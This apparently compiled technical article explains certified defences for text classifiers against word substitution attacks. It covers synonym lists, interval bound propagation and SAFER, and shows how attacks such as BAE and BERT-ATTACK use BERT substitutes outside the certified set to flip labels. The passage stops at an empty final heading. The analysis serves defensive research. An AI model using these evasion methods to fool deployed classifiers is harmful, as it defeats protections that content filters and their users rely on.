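# Synonym lists in certified text defences and the contextual substitutes that attacks use

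## Word substitution attacks and what a certificate promises

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed set. Typical uses are sorting news by topic, detecting fake news and separating favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. Much of the research on attacking classifiers uses film reviews from IMDB, labelled either positive or negative.

A word substitution attack replaces some words of a text with others of similar meaning, so that a person still reads the same opinion in it but the classifier returns a different label. Researchers call the altered text an adversarial example. Since 2019 they have also built classifiers that come with a proof that no choice of replacements will change the label, as long as every replacement is on a list that the defender fixed beforehand. Attackers don't have to use that list, and since 2020 several attacks have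 taken their replacements from a language model instead.

### How a few swapped words change a label

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) gave an early demonstration of a word substitution attack in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*. One review they attacked contained the phrase "terrible acting, terrible plot", and their classifier labelled it negative with 78.0% confidence. After they changed "terrible" to "horrific" or "horrifying", "considered" to "regarded" and "kids" to "youngsters", the classifier labelled it positive with 59.8% confidence. The attacker only had to submit texts and read the labels and confidence scores, without access to the classifier's inner workings. The attack succeeded on 97% of the reviews they tried and changed 14.7% of the words on average. When 20 volunteers labelled 100 of the altered reviews, 92.3% of their answers matched the original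 sentiment.

A fair swap is harder to define. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, require that the classifier give the new text a different label from the old one, and that a similarity score between the two texts stay above a chosen threshold. Neither requirement restricts where the new words come from, and attackers commonly use three sources.

The oldest source of substitute words is the thesaurus. The one most used in this field is WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms.

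Word vectors are another source of substitutes. A word vector is a list of numbers, often 300 of them, which a program computes for each word from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Words that people use in similar ways get similar numbers, so a word's nearest neighbours are candidates to replace it. However, plain word vectors also place "good" and "bad" close together, because the two words appear in similar contexts. Most work on word substitution therefore uses counter-fitted vectors, which researchers have adjusted to move synonyms closer together and antonyms further apart.

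The remaining source is a masked language model, such as the well-known BERT, which is a neural network that has learned to predict hidden words from the words on both sides. If the last word of "the food was good" is hidden, BERT ranks the words that would fit the gap. These are called contextual substitutes because they depend on the whole sentence, whereas a thesaurus entry for "good" is the same wherever the word occurs. A word that fits the gap may still change the meaning. Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020) point out in *BAE* that BERT may well propose "bad" here, which is grammatical but reverses the opinion. Attacks of this type filter out such candidates, but they can still greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020), which runs BERT on the full sentence to generate substitutes, cut one classifier's accuracy on IMDB reviews from 90.9% to 11.4%.

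### The certified set and the certificate

To prove anything about word swaps, a defender has to specify exactly which swaps are allowed. The standard definition comes from Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*. For a text of L words, x = x₁, x₂, …, x_L, the substitution set S(x,i) contains the words that may appear at position i. It always includes the original word xᵢ, so any word can be left unchanged. In practice the other members come from a fixed list, usually of near neighbours among counter-fitted vectors or of thesaurus entries.

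The certified set B(x) then holds every text that someone can build by choosing one word from each substitution set:

B(x) = { x′ = x′₁, …, x′_L : x′ᵢ ∈ S(x,i) for every i from 1 to L }

Every word may change at once, but the order and number of words must stay the same, so a text with even one inserted word lies outside B(x). The size of B(x) is the product of the sizes of the substitution sets, and it grows very fast. Jia and colleagues give a median of 10³¹ variants per IMDB review and a maximum of 10²⁷¹. Some definitions also cap the number of changed words. In *SAFER*, Ye, Gong and Liu (2020) write this cap as R and set it equal to L in their main experiments, which amounts to having no cap.

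A certificate for x is a proof that the classifier f gives the same answer throughout this set:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ ∈ B(x)

Interval bound propagation can produce such a proof by computing limits on every value inside the network. Randomized smoothing takes a majority vote over many randomly altered copies of the text, so its proof rests on sampling and holds with a stated probability. Either proof covers one text, one classifier and one set of variants. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) define a certificate relative to a "specification", a written statement of which changes are allowed, and name some known attacks, including paraphrasing, that fall outside theirs.

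A certified answer can still be wrong, because a classifier can give the same wrong label under every allowed substitution. Certified accuracy therefore counts only the test texts that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate.

### Two bounds on robust accuracy

The quantity that a defender would like to know is robust accuracy over B(x): the share of test texts for which the classifier gives the right label on every member of the set. For film reviews nobody can compute it directly. At a billion classifications a second, checking 10³¹ variants of a single review would take some 300 trillion years. What researchers can compute is a number below it and a number above it:

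certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

The left-hand inequality holds because a sound method never certifies a text that has a failing variant, so every certified text is robust. Some robust texts do not get a certificate, because the methods overestimate how much the swaps can change the network's output.

Accuracy under attack is the share of test texts that the classifier still labels correctly after a particular attack. It errs in the other direction, because it can overstate robustness. An attack proves that a text is not robust if it finds a variant in B(x) that gets the wrong label, but when it finds none, there may still be one among the variants it didn't try.

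How useful the pair of numbers is depends on the gap between them. Jia and colleagues measured both for three versions of the same small convolutional network on 1,000 IMDB reviews:

| How they trained the classifier | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| Ordinary training plus randomly swapped copies of each review | 0.3% | 35.2% |
| Training that also minimises the provable worst case | 74.2% | 75.0% |

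For the last version, robust accuracy on these reviews lies within a range of less than one percentage point. For the version with the randomly swapped copies, it could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%, which is too wide to tell us much.

The upper bound can also be far too high. Huang and colleagues measured the gap by checking every variant, which was feasible because they used short sentences and allowed few changes. With up to three keyboard typos per sentence, a classifier they had trained on adversarial examples kept 74.9% accuracy against the HotFlip attack, but its true accuracy across all variants was 25.8%. For synonym swaps the gap was much smaller, 76.8% against 74.6%, but no sentence had more than 5,136 variants, compared with up to 1.4 million for typos. HotFlip still missed some easy cases. One classifier withstood HotFlip on a favourable review that called a film the sort of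 romp "that hollywood too rarely provides", but labelled the sentence negative when "gives" replaced "provides".

### The containment condition

Both inequalities refer to the same set B(x). The lower bound always uses this set, but the upper bound may not, because an attack may produce texts that the defender never listed. In that case, the chain of inequalities no longer follows.

Jia and colleagues took their substitution sets from the attack by Alzantot and colleagues. In its original form, that attack swaps one word at a time and looks up neighbours in the altered text. It can therefore swap the same word twice and reach a neighbour of a neighbour, which is not on the original word's list. Jia and colleagues based all allowed swaps on the original text and ruled out repeated ones, which kept the attack within the substitution sets and made their 75.0% a proper upper bound.

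Let A(x) be the set of all texts that a given attack can produce from x. A certificate over B(x) covers the attack if and only if A(x) ⊆ B(x), meaning that every text the attack can produce is also in the certified set. Membership in B(x) requires x′ᵢ ∈ S(x,i) at every position, so a single unlisted substitute puts the text outside B(x). The certificate therefore proves nothing about a review with one unlisted substitute, even if twenty other swaps in it are listed.

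The classifier may well be right about a text outside the set, and one that holds steady over 10³¹ variants could be steadier in general. That would have to be tested by experiment, because the proof covers only texts in the set. Accuracy under attack can therefore fall below certified accuracy. A classifier with 74% certified accuracy might keep only 40% (an invented figure) against an attack that uses unlisted words, and both numbers would be correct, since they describe different sets of texts.

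Ye and colleagues report that the attack by Jin and colleagues lowers the accuracy of an undefended BERT classifier on IMDB from 91% to 20.1%. They then argue that because their own defended version has a certified accuracy of 87.35%, its accuracy under attack must be at least that high. This follows only if the attack takes its words from their synonym table. In the settings that Jin and colleagues published, the attack considers up to 50 neighbours of each word with a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more, while the table of Ye and colleagues includes only words at 0.8 or more. The two teams processed their vectors somewhat differently, so the thresholds are not strictly comparable, but the published settings do not restrict the attack to words in the table.

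A sentence from Garg and Ramakrishnan makes the mismatch concrete: "This film offers many delights and surprises." Suppose that a defender's list (an invented one) allows "movie" and "flick" for "film", and "numerous" and "several" for "many". Changing "film" to "movie" gives a text inside B(x), and a certificate for the sentence guarantees its label. The attack by Garg and Ramakrishnan made that change and one more, with BERT as the source of the words: "This movie offers enough delights and surprises." A BERT classifier that had labelled the original positive labelled this version negative. Since "enough" is not in the substitution set for "many", the new sentence lies outside B(x), and the listed swap from "film" to "movie" does nothing to bring it back. (Whether "enough" really means the same as "many" is a fair question, but a separate one.)

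Small gaps in a synonym list matter more as an attack changes more words. Suppose, for illustration, that each substituted word has a 0.9 chance of being on the list, independently of the others. A text with five changed words then has about a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of being inside the certified set. Raising that to 95% would require a chance of about 0.99 for each word. Five changes is also few for a full-length review. When Jin and colleagues attacked BERT on IMDB reviews averaging 215 words, they changed 6.1% of the words, or roughly 13 per review. At 0.9 per word, the chance that all 13 are on the list is about 25% (0.9¹³).

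Even the 59% figure is too favourable to the defender, because it treats the attack as a single random draw. A real attack tries many candidate texts and needs only one that works. If a text is certified, no candidate inside B(x) can work, so an attack that keeps searching until it succeeds will end up outside B(x) whenever a successful candidate exists, however good the list is on average.

Researchers who build certified defences know about the problem. Ye and colleagues left what they call the "out-of-list attack" to future work. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* objected that a defender cannot limit which synonym table an attacker uses, and that some attackers generate synonyms on the fly with BERT. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, call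 it unrealistic to assume access to the attacker's synonyms, but define their own certified set by nearest neighbours among word vectors. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, make the same criticism and use the same definition. *CluCERT* (2025), a defence for large language models, also uses a list, in this case a pool of replacements centred on WordNet. The fixed list is therefore still in use seven years after the first certificates of this type, which raises the question of what the proof is worth when the attacker does not use the list.

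## How fixed synonym lists are built and what they leave out

Fixed lists usually start from counter-fitted word vectors. Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016) developed counter-fitting for dialogue systems in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*. A program that helps people find a restaurant has to treat "pricey" as a synonym of "expensive" and "cheaper" as something different. In GloVe, a widely used set of ordinary word vectors, both words are among the five nearest neighbours of "expensive".

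### Counter-fitting step by step

Counter-fitting starts from existing vectors, a list of synonym pairs and a list of antonym pairs. The distance between two words is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. It is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. Write d for the distance between two words before the adjustment and d′ for the distance after it. A program then moves the vectors, in many small steps, to make the sum of these penalties as small as it can:

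- max(0, 1 − d′) for every antonym pair, which drops to zero once the two vectors are at right angles or further apart
- d′ for every synonym pair, which is zero only when the two vectors point the same way
- max(0, d′ − d) for every pair of words that started within a distance of 0.2, which discourages old neighbours from drifting apart

If "expensive" and "cheap" start at a distance of 0.3 (an invented figure), the pair adds 0.7 to the total, and the program can reduce that amount only by moving the two words apart. The penalty on old neighbours helps preserve the arrangement of the rest of the vocabulary. It also spreads the effect to words on neither list, because a word that moves tends to take its neighbours along.

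This indirect effect matters for many words. Mrkšić and colleagues used 31,828 synonym pairs and 12,802 antonym pairs for a vocabulary of 76,427 words. The synonyms came from a database of paraphrases, and the antonyms from that database and WordNet. The synonym pairs can cover at most 63,656 words, two per pair, so at least 12,771 words have no listed synonym. The neighbours of those words depend on the original vectors and on how the vectors around them moved.

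The five nearest neighbours of three words show what changes:

| Word | Before counter-fitting | After counter-fitting |
|---|---|---|
| east | west, north, south, southeast, northeast | eastward, eastern, easterly |
| expensive | pricey, cheaper, costly, overpriced, inexpensive | costly, pricy, overpriced, pricey, afford |
| British | American, Australian, Britain, European, England | Brits, London, BBC, UK, Britain |

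The opposites have gone, which is an improvement, but some of the remaining neighbours are not synonyms. "Afford" does not mean "expensive", and "London" and "BBC" are only associated with "British". "East" has only three neighbours left. On SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people have ranked by similarity, counter-fitting raised GloVe's correlation with the human ranking from 0.41 to 0.58. The average individual annotator reached 0.78.

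### The eight-neighbour list

Alzantot and colleagues use these vectors to find replacement words for their attack. For each word, they take the eight nearest neighbours and drop any that lie more than 0.5 away in Euclidean (straight-line) distance. A language model then ranks the remaining candidates by how well they fit between the surrounding words, and the attack keeps the top four. It inserts whichever of these most raises the score of the wrong label. The attack does not replace common articles and prepositions.

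The cap of eight only affects words with more than eight close neighbours. For other words, the distance limit determines how many substitutes there are, and it can leave none. The ranking sets no minimum standard, so if only four candidates are left, all four pass however badly they fit.

The attack by Alzantot and colleagues chooses each swap based on the already altered text, so a swap at one position can allow or forbid a swap at the next, and the order of the swaps matters. This is good enough for an attack, which only needs substitutes to try. A proof has to cover a definite set B(x), so the substitution set S(x,i) must depend only on the original text x and the position i.

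### The changes that made the set definable

Jia and colleagues, who tied every swap to the original text, also replaced the ranking with a threshold. A neighbour w of the word xᵢ belongs to S(x,i) if

log P(passage with w at position i) ≥ log P(original passage) − 5

where P is the probability that a language model assigns to the passage, and the passage runs from six words before position i to six words after it. If the logarithms are natural ones, a swap may make the passage about 148 times less probable (e⁵) and still pass. Alzantot and colleagues had a slower model and could look only one word to each side.

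Since the filter reads the surrounding words, the same word can have different substitution sets in different sentences, so the notation is S(x,i) rather than S(xᵢ). But the filter always checks each substitute against the original surrounding words. In an invented example, "make a decision", the verb "take" fits before "a decision" and the noun "choice" fits after "make a", so both could pass. The certified set would then also contain "take a choice", which the filter has not checked. Checking combinations would bring back the problem the change was meant to solve.

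Jia and colleagues apply the filter only at test time. During training they prepare the classifier for every neighbour, including those the language model would filter out, so that it does not become specialised to one language model. Their certificates cover only the filtered sets.

### A table with a similarity threshold

*SAFER*, the defence by Ye and colleagues, builds its synonym list more simply. The only test is a threshold of 0.8 on the cosine similarity between word vectors, with no cap on the number of synonyms and no language model. The vectors are again counter-fitted GloVe vectors, with one more processing step applied.

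The proof assumes that the synonym relation is symmetric, meaning that if "film" is on the list for "movie", then "movie" is on the list for "film". A similarity threshold guarantees this because the angle between two vectors is the same in both directions. A list of nearest neighbours may not be symmetric, since a rare word can have "good" among its eight nearest neighbours while "good" has eight others that are closer.

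Without a language model, the table gives a word the same substitutes in every sentence, as do the nearest-neighbour lists of Bouri and Saoud and of Bouri and colleagues.

Ye and colleagues also build a second, larger set of substitutes for each word. They follow chains of synonyms (a synonym of a synonym, and so on) and keep the words most similar to the starting word, up to 100. The defence makes random copies of a text by replacing its words with others from this larger set, and the classifier votes on the copies. The certificate covers only swaps from the synonym table, so a word that appears only in the larger set is an unlisted substitute, even if the classifier has voted on copies that contain it.

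### Thesaurus lists and word senses

A thesaurus avoids words that are merely associated, since people have decided what counts as a synonym. But a program that looks up a word by its spelling mixes synonyms for different senses. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, illustrate this with the sentence "I highly recommend it". WordNet lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word. For "recommend" in the sense of expressing a good opinion, it lists only "commend". For the sense of pushing for something, as when a travel agent recommends staying at home, it lists "urge" and "advocate". The program pools all three, and one of the results is "I highly urge it".

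Pooling synonyms from different senses of a word is common in practice. Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 swaps made by PWWS, an attack that takes its substitutes from WordNet, in news stories that had fooled a BERT classifier. Only 20.2% of the new words were synonyms for the sense that the original word had in its sentence. Another 75.4% belonged to a different sense, and most of the rest were other forms of the same word. These shares are estimates because a program determined the senses, but some mismatches are obvious. In a story about the poisoning of the Ukrainian politician Viktor Yushchenko, the attack changed a scientist "who analyzed his blood" into one who analysed his "lineage".

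A defender could look up only the sense that fits, which would make the list cleaner but very short. For "recommend" in a film review, it would contain only "commend", although most readers would also accept "endorse".

### How much of the vocabulary has substitutes

Jia and colleagues found that chains of neighbours in their list connect 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". They were testing whether a classifier could represent all neighbouring words by the same vector, which would make it trivial to prove that no swap between them affects the classifier. Because neighbours have neighbours of their own, all 19,122 words would have to share one vector, and the classifier would be useless for film reviews because it couldn't tell "good" from "terrible".

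In the same count, 24,389 words, about 49% of the vocabulary, have no neighbours. Jia and colleagues give 79%, which is the share among words outside the giant class. By subtraction, the other 6,489 words outside that class form smaller groups.

For nearly half the vocabulary, then, the substitution set contains only the word itself. Some of these empty lists are correct, since a surname has no synonym. The figure counts each word once, however often people use it, so it doesn't mean that half the words in a review have no substitutes.

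Gaps like these can also affect what a classifier learns. Words outside the 50,000 have no substitutes either, and Jia and colleagues noticed that training for provable robustness would strongly encourage a classifier to rely on them, because the attacker isn't allowed to replace them. They considered this a legitimate way to get high certified accuracy but not a sound strategy in general, so they deleted those words from every review. They kept the words inside the vocabulary that have no neighbours, and the same incentive presumably applies to those.

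### Why 10³¹ variants can still be too few

An IMDB review can reach the median of 10³¹ listed variants even if most of its words have no listed substitutes. A word with eight substitutes has nine options, counting the original, so 33 such words in a 200-word review are enough to give 9³³, or about 3 × 10³¹, variants. A high count therefore doesn't mean that the list includes everything an attacker might write.

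Because of the same multiplication, small omissions at each position can exclude most of the acceptable variants. If readers would accept just one more word at each of those 33 positions, the number of acceptable variants would rise from 9³³ to 10³³, and the list, which still contains 9³³, would cover about 3% of them. If readers would accept eight more words at each position, the list would cover less than one variant in a billion.

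People are poor at thinking of substitutes for a word, so it is hard to establish how many readers would accept. Earlier collections relied on substitutes that people recalled. *Swords* (Lee, Donahue and colleagues, 2021) instead took candidates from a thesaurus and asked people to judge whether each one suited the sentence. This produced 4.1 times as many substitutes per word as the largest earlier collection, at the same level of quality. However, words missing from the thesaurus were never judged.

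Comparing lists from different sources can also reveal omissions. *SemRoDe* (2024), a paper on training classifiers to resist word-level attacks, finds that the lists' vocabularies overlap heavily, but the lists share few substitutes for any given word. Chiang and Lee found that a word's 30 nearest counter-fitted neighbours include, on average, only about one of its WordNet synonyms, counting all senses. An attacker who uses a different source from the defender will therefore often pick substitutes missing from the defender's list without trying to.

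Some of BERT's suggestions could never appear on a counter-fitted list. *SemRoDe* reports that a counter-fitted vocabulary shares 20,994 entries with a contextual model's vocabulary of 30,522, the same size as BERT's. The other 9,528 entries have no counter-fitted vector, so they cannot be listed as a neighbour of any word. Many of them are word fragments or symbols, which are of little use in attacks, so fewer than 9,528 usable words are missing.

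### Omission and false inclusion

Let T(x,i) be the set of words that a careful reader would accept at position i as keeping the meaning of the text. A list can have omissions, which are words in T(x,i) that are missing from S(x,i), and false inclusions, which are words in S(x,i) that are not in T(x,i).

Jia and colleagues printed randomly chosen examples of successful attacks on their classifiers, and false inclusions are easy to find among them. One review complains of "some of the worst writing and directing of the entire year", and the attack changed "worst" to "toughest". The same swap occurs in three of the ten examples for the classifier with ordinary training. Elsewhere, an attack changed "incredible" to "unthinkable" in a viewer's comment on how the film-makers had done something, and another changed "shot on a small budget" to "murdered on a tiny budget".

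The word "shot" also shows why a table that gives a word the same synonyms in every sentence cannot avoid both false inclusions and omissions. In a crime report "murdered" might pass as a substitute for it, and in a film review "filmed" would. Listing both words causes a false inclusion in each text, and dropping one causes an omission in the text where that word was right. A language-model filter can remove "murdered" from the film review, but it cannot add "filmed" if the table lacks it. The filter of Jia and colleagues evidently did not remove "murdered" there.

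Loosening the distance limit lets in more wrong substitutes, while tightening it excludes more good ones. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) points out that relaxing the limit can give any number of substitutes, but that these will include antonyms and words that are related but not similar. Chiang and Lee list 30 counter-fitted neighbours of "team", which include "squad" and "group" but also "computer" and "appliance". A tighter limit would remove good substitutes along with the bad because the distances between vectors are sometimes wrong. When Mrkšić and colleagues applied counter-fitting to another set of vectors, "dinner" and "breakfast" remained much too close together, while "strength" and "might" remained much too far apart.

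The two errors affect a certificate differently. A false inclusion does not invalidate the proof, but it makes the proof harder to obtain, because the classifier must give the same answer when "worst" is replaced with "toughest". Jia and colleagues suggest that noise in the allowed swaps may be one reason why their classifiers, which were trained to be provably robust, fitted even the training reviews poorly. False inclusions can also make a classifier look weaker than it is, because an attack counts as successful even if it changes the text's meaning along with its label. This matters less for sentiment, because the verdict usually appears more than once in a long review. The readers recruited by Alzantot and colleagues mostly still recognised the original sentiment, although they rated the altered texts 2.23 on average on a scale from 1 (very similar to the original) to 4 (very different).

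Omitting words from a list, by contrast, can raise the share of texts on which a given classifier is robust but cannot lower it. Omissions shrink B(x), and a classifier that gives the same answer for every text in a set also gives that answer for every text in any subset. With an empty list, B(x) contains only the original text, so every correctly classified review counts as robust.

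## How a defence turns the list into a guarantee

A classifier converts each word into a vector and calculates a score from the vectors. To prove something about every listed substitute at once, Jia and colleagues replace the separate vectors with a range of numbers that contains all of them, then work out which scores that range could produce. This method, called interval bound propagation, comes from computer vision, where small changes in a pixel's brightness already form a range. Because a word is either swapped or not, the defender has to build the range from the list.

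### A box around the listed words

Write φ(w) for the vector of word w and φ(w)ⱼ for its j-th coordinate. At position i, the limits for coordinate j are the smallest and largest values among the listed words:

lowᵢⱼ = min of φ(w)ⱼ over all w ∈ S(x,i)

highᵢⱼ = max of φ(w)ⱼ over all w ∈ S(x,i)

These limits are the sides of the smallest axis-aligned box that contains all the listed vectors. With two coordinates, the box is a rectangle.

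An invented classifier uses two coordinates, u and v, and labels a one-word review positive if the score 2u − v is above 0. The review is "good", and the defender's list allows "fine" and "decent" as substitutes. The list omits two other words that an attacker might try.

| Word | Vector (u, v) | Listed? | Score 2u − v |
|---|---|---|---|
| good (the original) | (1.0, 0.2) | yes | 1.8 |
| fine | (1.2, 0.4) | yes | 2.0 |
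| decent | (0.7, 0.1) | yes | 1.3 |
| pleasant | (0.9, 0.3) | no | 1.5 |
| solid | (0.3, 0.9) | no | −0.3 |

The box runs from 0.7 to 1.2 in u and from 0.1 to 0.4 in v. The score is lowest where u is smallest and v is largest, so the guaranteed minimum is 2 × 0.7 − 0.4 = 1.0. Because this is above 0, the defence certifies the review.

No listed word is at that worst corner, (0.7, 0.4). The lowest score of any listed word is 1.3, so the box underestimates it by 0.3. If the classifier needed a score above 1.1 to label a review positive, all three listed words would pass, but the method couldn't prove it.

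### From the box to the label

A real network has several layers, and the method computes new limits after each one. For a layer that multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them up, it is easiest to use the centre of the box and its half-widths. In the example, the centre is (0.95, 0.25), which scores 1.65. The half-widths are 0.25 and 0.15. Multiplied by the sizes of the weights, 2 and 1, they add up to 0.65, so the score lies between 1.0 and 2.3. For weights a and a constant b, the general rule is

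centre of output = a · (low + high)/2 + b

half-width of output = |a| · (high − low)/2

Many networks then apply a function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. ReLU never decreases when its input increases, so applying it to both limits gives the new limits. Jia and colleagues added rules for two more operations. When a network multiplies two uncertain values, the smallest and largest possible results are among the four products of their limits. Softmax turns a set of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. One probability is highest when its own score is at the upper limit and all the others are at their lower limits. With these rules, the method also works for LSTMs, which read a text word by word, and for networks with attention, which weigh words against each other.

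The last layer gives a range for each label's score. If the lower limit for the correct label is above every other label's upper limit, no combination of listed words can change the answer. Computing certificates for 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while running the attack by Alzantot and colleagues on the same reviews took over 3 hours.

The method is fast, but its ranges can be too wide because it ignores how values inside the network depend on each other. Suppose one layer computes p = 2u − v and q = u, and the next computes p − 2q. By algebra the result is −v, which lies between −0.4 and −0.1. But the method uses only the separate ranges of p (1.0 to 2.3) and q (0.7 to 1.2), so it gets a range from −1.4 to 0.9, which is 2.3 wide instead of 0.3. Over many layers, this widening can make the final range useless even for a robust classifier. Jia and colleagues suggest this as a reason why their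 LSTM, which passes information through a step for every word, reached only 63.0% certified accuracy on IMDB.

### Training on the worst case

With ordinary training, almost no review gets a certificate. Jia and colleagues therefore trained their classifiers to keep the final range narrow. Training normally means adjusting a network to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. They minimised a mixture instead:

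(1 − κ) × loss on the original review + κ × upper limit of the loss over the box

The weight κ was at most 0.8 for the IMDB classifiers. Full-size boxes are hard to train on from the start, so Jia and colleagues started each box at the original word's vector and gradually enlarged it. When they used full-size boxes throughout training, the convolutional network's certified accuracy on development reviews fell from 72.5% to 67.6%.

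The list comes from counter-fitted vectors, but the classifier uses ordinary GloVe vectors, in which listed synonyms may be far apart. Jia and colleagues therefore added a trainable layer that transforms every word's vector before the method computes the boxes. Training can then move the listed synonyms' vectors so that they fit into smaller boxes. Without that layer, or with the boxes computed before it, they could not get a convolutional network above 52.2% certified accuracy on development reviews.

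The resulting network had 74.2% certified accuracy and 75.0% accuracy under the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues. Training for the guarantee lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews to 81%, from 89% with ordinary training.

The training worked well against substitutions from the list. The genetic attack either fooled the trained network by changing a couple of words or failed, whereas it could gradually fool the ordinary network with many small changes. The attack succeeded mostly on reviews where the trained network already had low confidence in the correct label. That confidence had been above 70% in only 14% of these reviews, against 92% for the ordinary network.

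### Unlisted words inside and outside the box

In the invented example, an attacker who replaces "good" with "solid" gets a score of −0.3 and a negative label. The certificate is still correct because it did not cover "solid". Widening the box to include that word would lower the guaranteed minimum to 2 × 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.3, and the review would lose its certificate.

"Pleasant" is also unlisted, but its vector lies inside the box. The proof applies to every point in the box, whether or not a listed word is there, so this swap is safe. An interval proof therefore covers every text of the same length whose word vectors all lie within the boxes, which is somewhat more than B(x). A defender could search the vocabulary for words inside each box and add them to the list without weakening the certificate.

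This coverage is accidental because it depends on where the classifier places a word, not on what the word means. "Dreadful" could lie in the same box, and the certificate would then prove that the classifier gives the one-word reviews "good" and "dreadful" the same label.

With only two coordinates, unlisted words also probably fall inside the box by accident more often than they would in practice. A GloVe vector has 300 coordinates, and an unlisted word must fall within the limits on all of them. If it had a 0.99 chance on each coordinate, independently of the others, it would have about a 5% chance of being inside the box (0.99³⁰⁰). Real coordinates are not independent, so this only illustrates how quickly the chance can shrink as coordinates are added.

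Training for certificates tends to make the boxes narrower. Jia and colleagues measured the boxes' average width relative to the spread of the vocabulary. After robust training of the convolutional network, the box was narrower than in the original GloVe vectors for 78.2% of the words that have neighbours, compared with 54.5% after ordinary training. Their extra layer applies the same transformation to all words, so it may move an unlisted synonym together with the listed ones, but the training doesn't require this.

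Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness-Aware Word Embedding Improves Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, trained the word vectors themselves. Their training penalises the width of the box around each word's listed synonyms. It also pushes the word away from a random sample of the vocabulary, up to a set distance, so that the vectors don't all collapse together. Combined with interval training, this raised certified accuracy on IMDB from 76.73% to 84.78%. A true synonym that is missing from the list isn't pulled towards the box, and if it turns up in the random sample, the training pushes it away. Training that improves the guarantee for listed words can therefore make it rarer for unlisted synonyms to fall inside the box by chance. Wang and colleagues also claim good results on unseen substitutions, but those would come from how the classifier generalises, not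 from the certificate.

### SAFER's vote and the overlap condition

Interval bounds need access to every layer of the network. They also work on word vectors, which rules out classifiers that read characters or, like BERT, fragments of words. *SAFER*, the defence by Ye and colleagues, needs only the labels that a classifier returns, so it also works for BERT.

To make each random copy for its vote, the defence picks a word at each position uniformly at random from P(w), the larger set for the original word w. This set has up to 100 words, including w itself. The choices at different positions are independent. Let g(x,c) be the probability that the classifier gives label c to a random copy of x. The defended classifier returns the label c with the highest g(x,c).

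Now suppose an attacker replaces "film" with "movie". Copies of the original draw a word from P(film) at that position, and copies of the altered text draw from P(movie). If the two sets have 95 of their 100 words in common, 95% of the draws come from the shared words, and on those the two texts produce the same copies with the same probability. Only the remaining 5% can change the vote. Ye and colleagues therefore compute, for each word, the smallest overlap with any listed synonym:

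q(w) = min of |P(w) ∩ P(w′)| / |P(w)| over all listed synonyms w′ of w

They multiply these overlaps across the text and subtract the product from 1:

Q = 1 − q(x₁) × q(x₂) × … × q(x_L)

No combination of listed swaps can change the probability of any label by more than Q. In the worst case the correct label loses Q and the runner-up gains Q, so the text has a certificate if

g(x, correct label) − g(x, runner-up) > 2Q

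Computing the exact probabilities would require classifying every possible copy. Ye and colleagues instead estimate them from 5,000 random copies and allow a 1% risk of error. With two labels, the measured gap must therefore exceed 2Q by at least about 0.046.

An invented example shows how demanding this is. Suppose 95% of the copies of a review get the correct label, a gap of 0.90 over the wrong one. After the allowance for sampling, Q must be below about 0.427. The review can then contain at most 27 replaceable words if each has an overlap of 0.98, and at most five if each has an overlap of 0.9.

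Film reviews often have more than 27 replaceable words, so most overlaps have to be exactly 1. Chains of synonyms make this possible. If the group of words that chains connect to "film" has no more than 100 members, each member's larger set is the whole group. The overlap is then exactly 1, and swapping one member for another doesn't reduce the product. Only words in larger groups reduce it.

This also explains why the limit of 100 matters. For a convolutional network on IMDB, a limit of 20 gave 65.58% certified accuracy and a limit of 100 gave 81.16%. At 1,000 the overlaps were larger still, but the random copies differed so much from the original that accuracy on unaltered reviews fell to 67.54% and certified accuracy fell to 65.13%.

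Ye and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 87.35% with BERT on IMDB. Wang and colleagues list 69.20% for the same defence, also with BERT on IMDB, a figure they took from a 2022 paper by Zhao and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues' experiment used the substitutions of Jia and colleagues instead of Ye and colleagues' own table. The two experiments may differ in other ways, but an 18-point gap is a good reason to check that certified accuracies refer to the same list before comparing them.

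### When the sets do not overlap

In the earlier swap from "many" to "enough", if the larger sets of the two words have nothing in common, every copy of the original has a word from P(many) at that position, and every copy of the altered text has a word from P(enough). No text can then appear in both votes, so even if all 5,000 copies of the original got the correct label, the defender would learn nothing about copies of the altered text.

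The formula gives the same result. An overlap of 0 makes the product 0, so Q = 1 and the gap would have to exceed 2, but no gap can be larger than 1. A single substitute of this kind makes this requirement impossible to meet, however well the sets overlap at the other positions.

Ye and colleagues prove that no calculation using only the vote shares on the original text can give better limits than theirs. With Q = 1, one can always construct a classifier that is unanimous on the original and unanimously wrong on the altered text. The actual classifier may behave much better, but one can't establish that from its votes on the original.

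Zero overlap is easy to produce because words in separate synonym groups always have larger sets that share no words. If a word has no listed synonyms, its larger set contains only the word itself, so that set has zero overlap with the larger set of any replacement.

SAFER's certificate can also accidentally cover words that the synonym table doesn't list as synonyms of the original word. If a synonym of a synonym belongs to the same group of no more than 100 words, it has the same larger set as the original word, so the probabilities are identical before and after the swap and the certificate covers it. In larger groups, the two sets may overlap only partially, and the defender would have to calculate the overlap.

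### Training inside the convex hull

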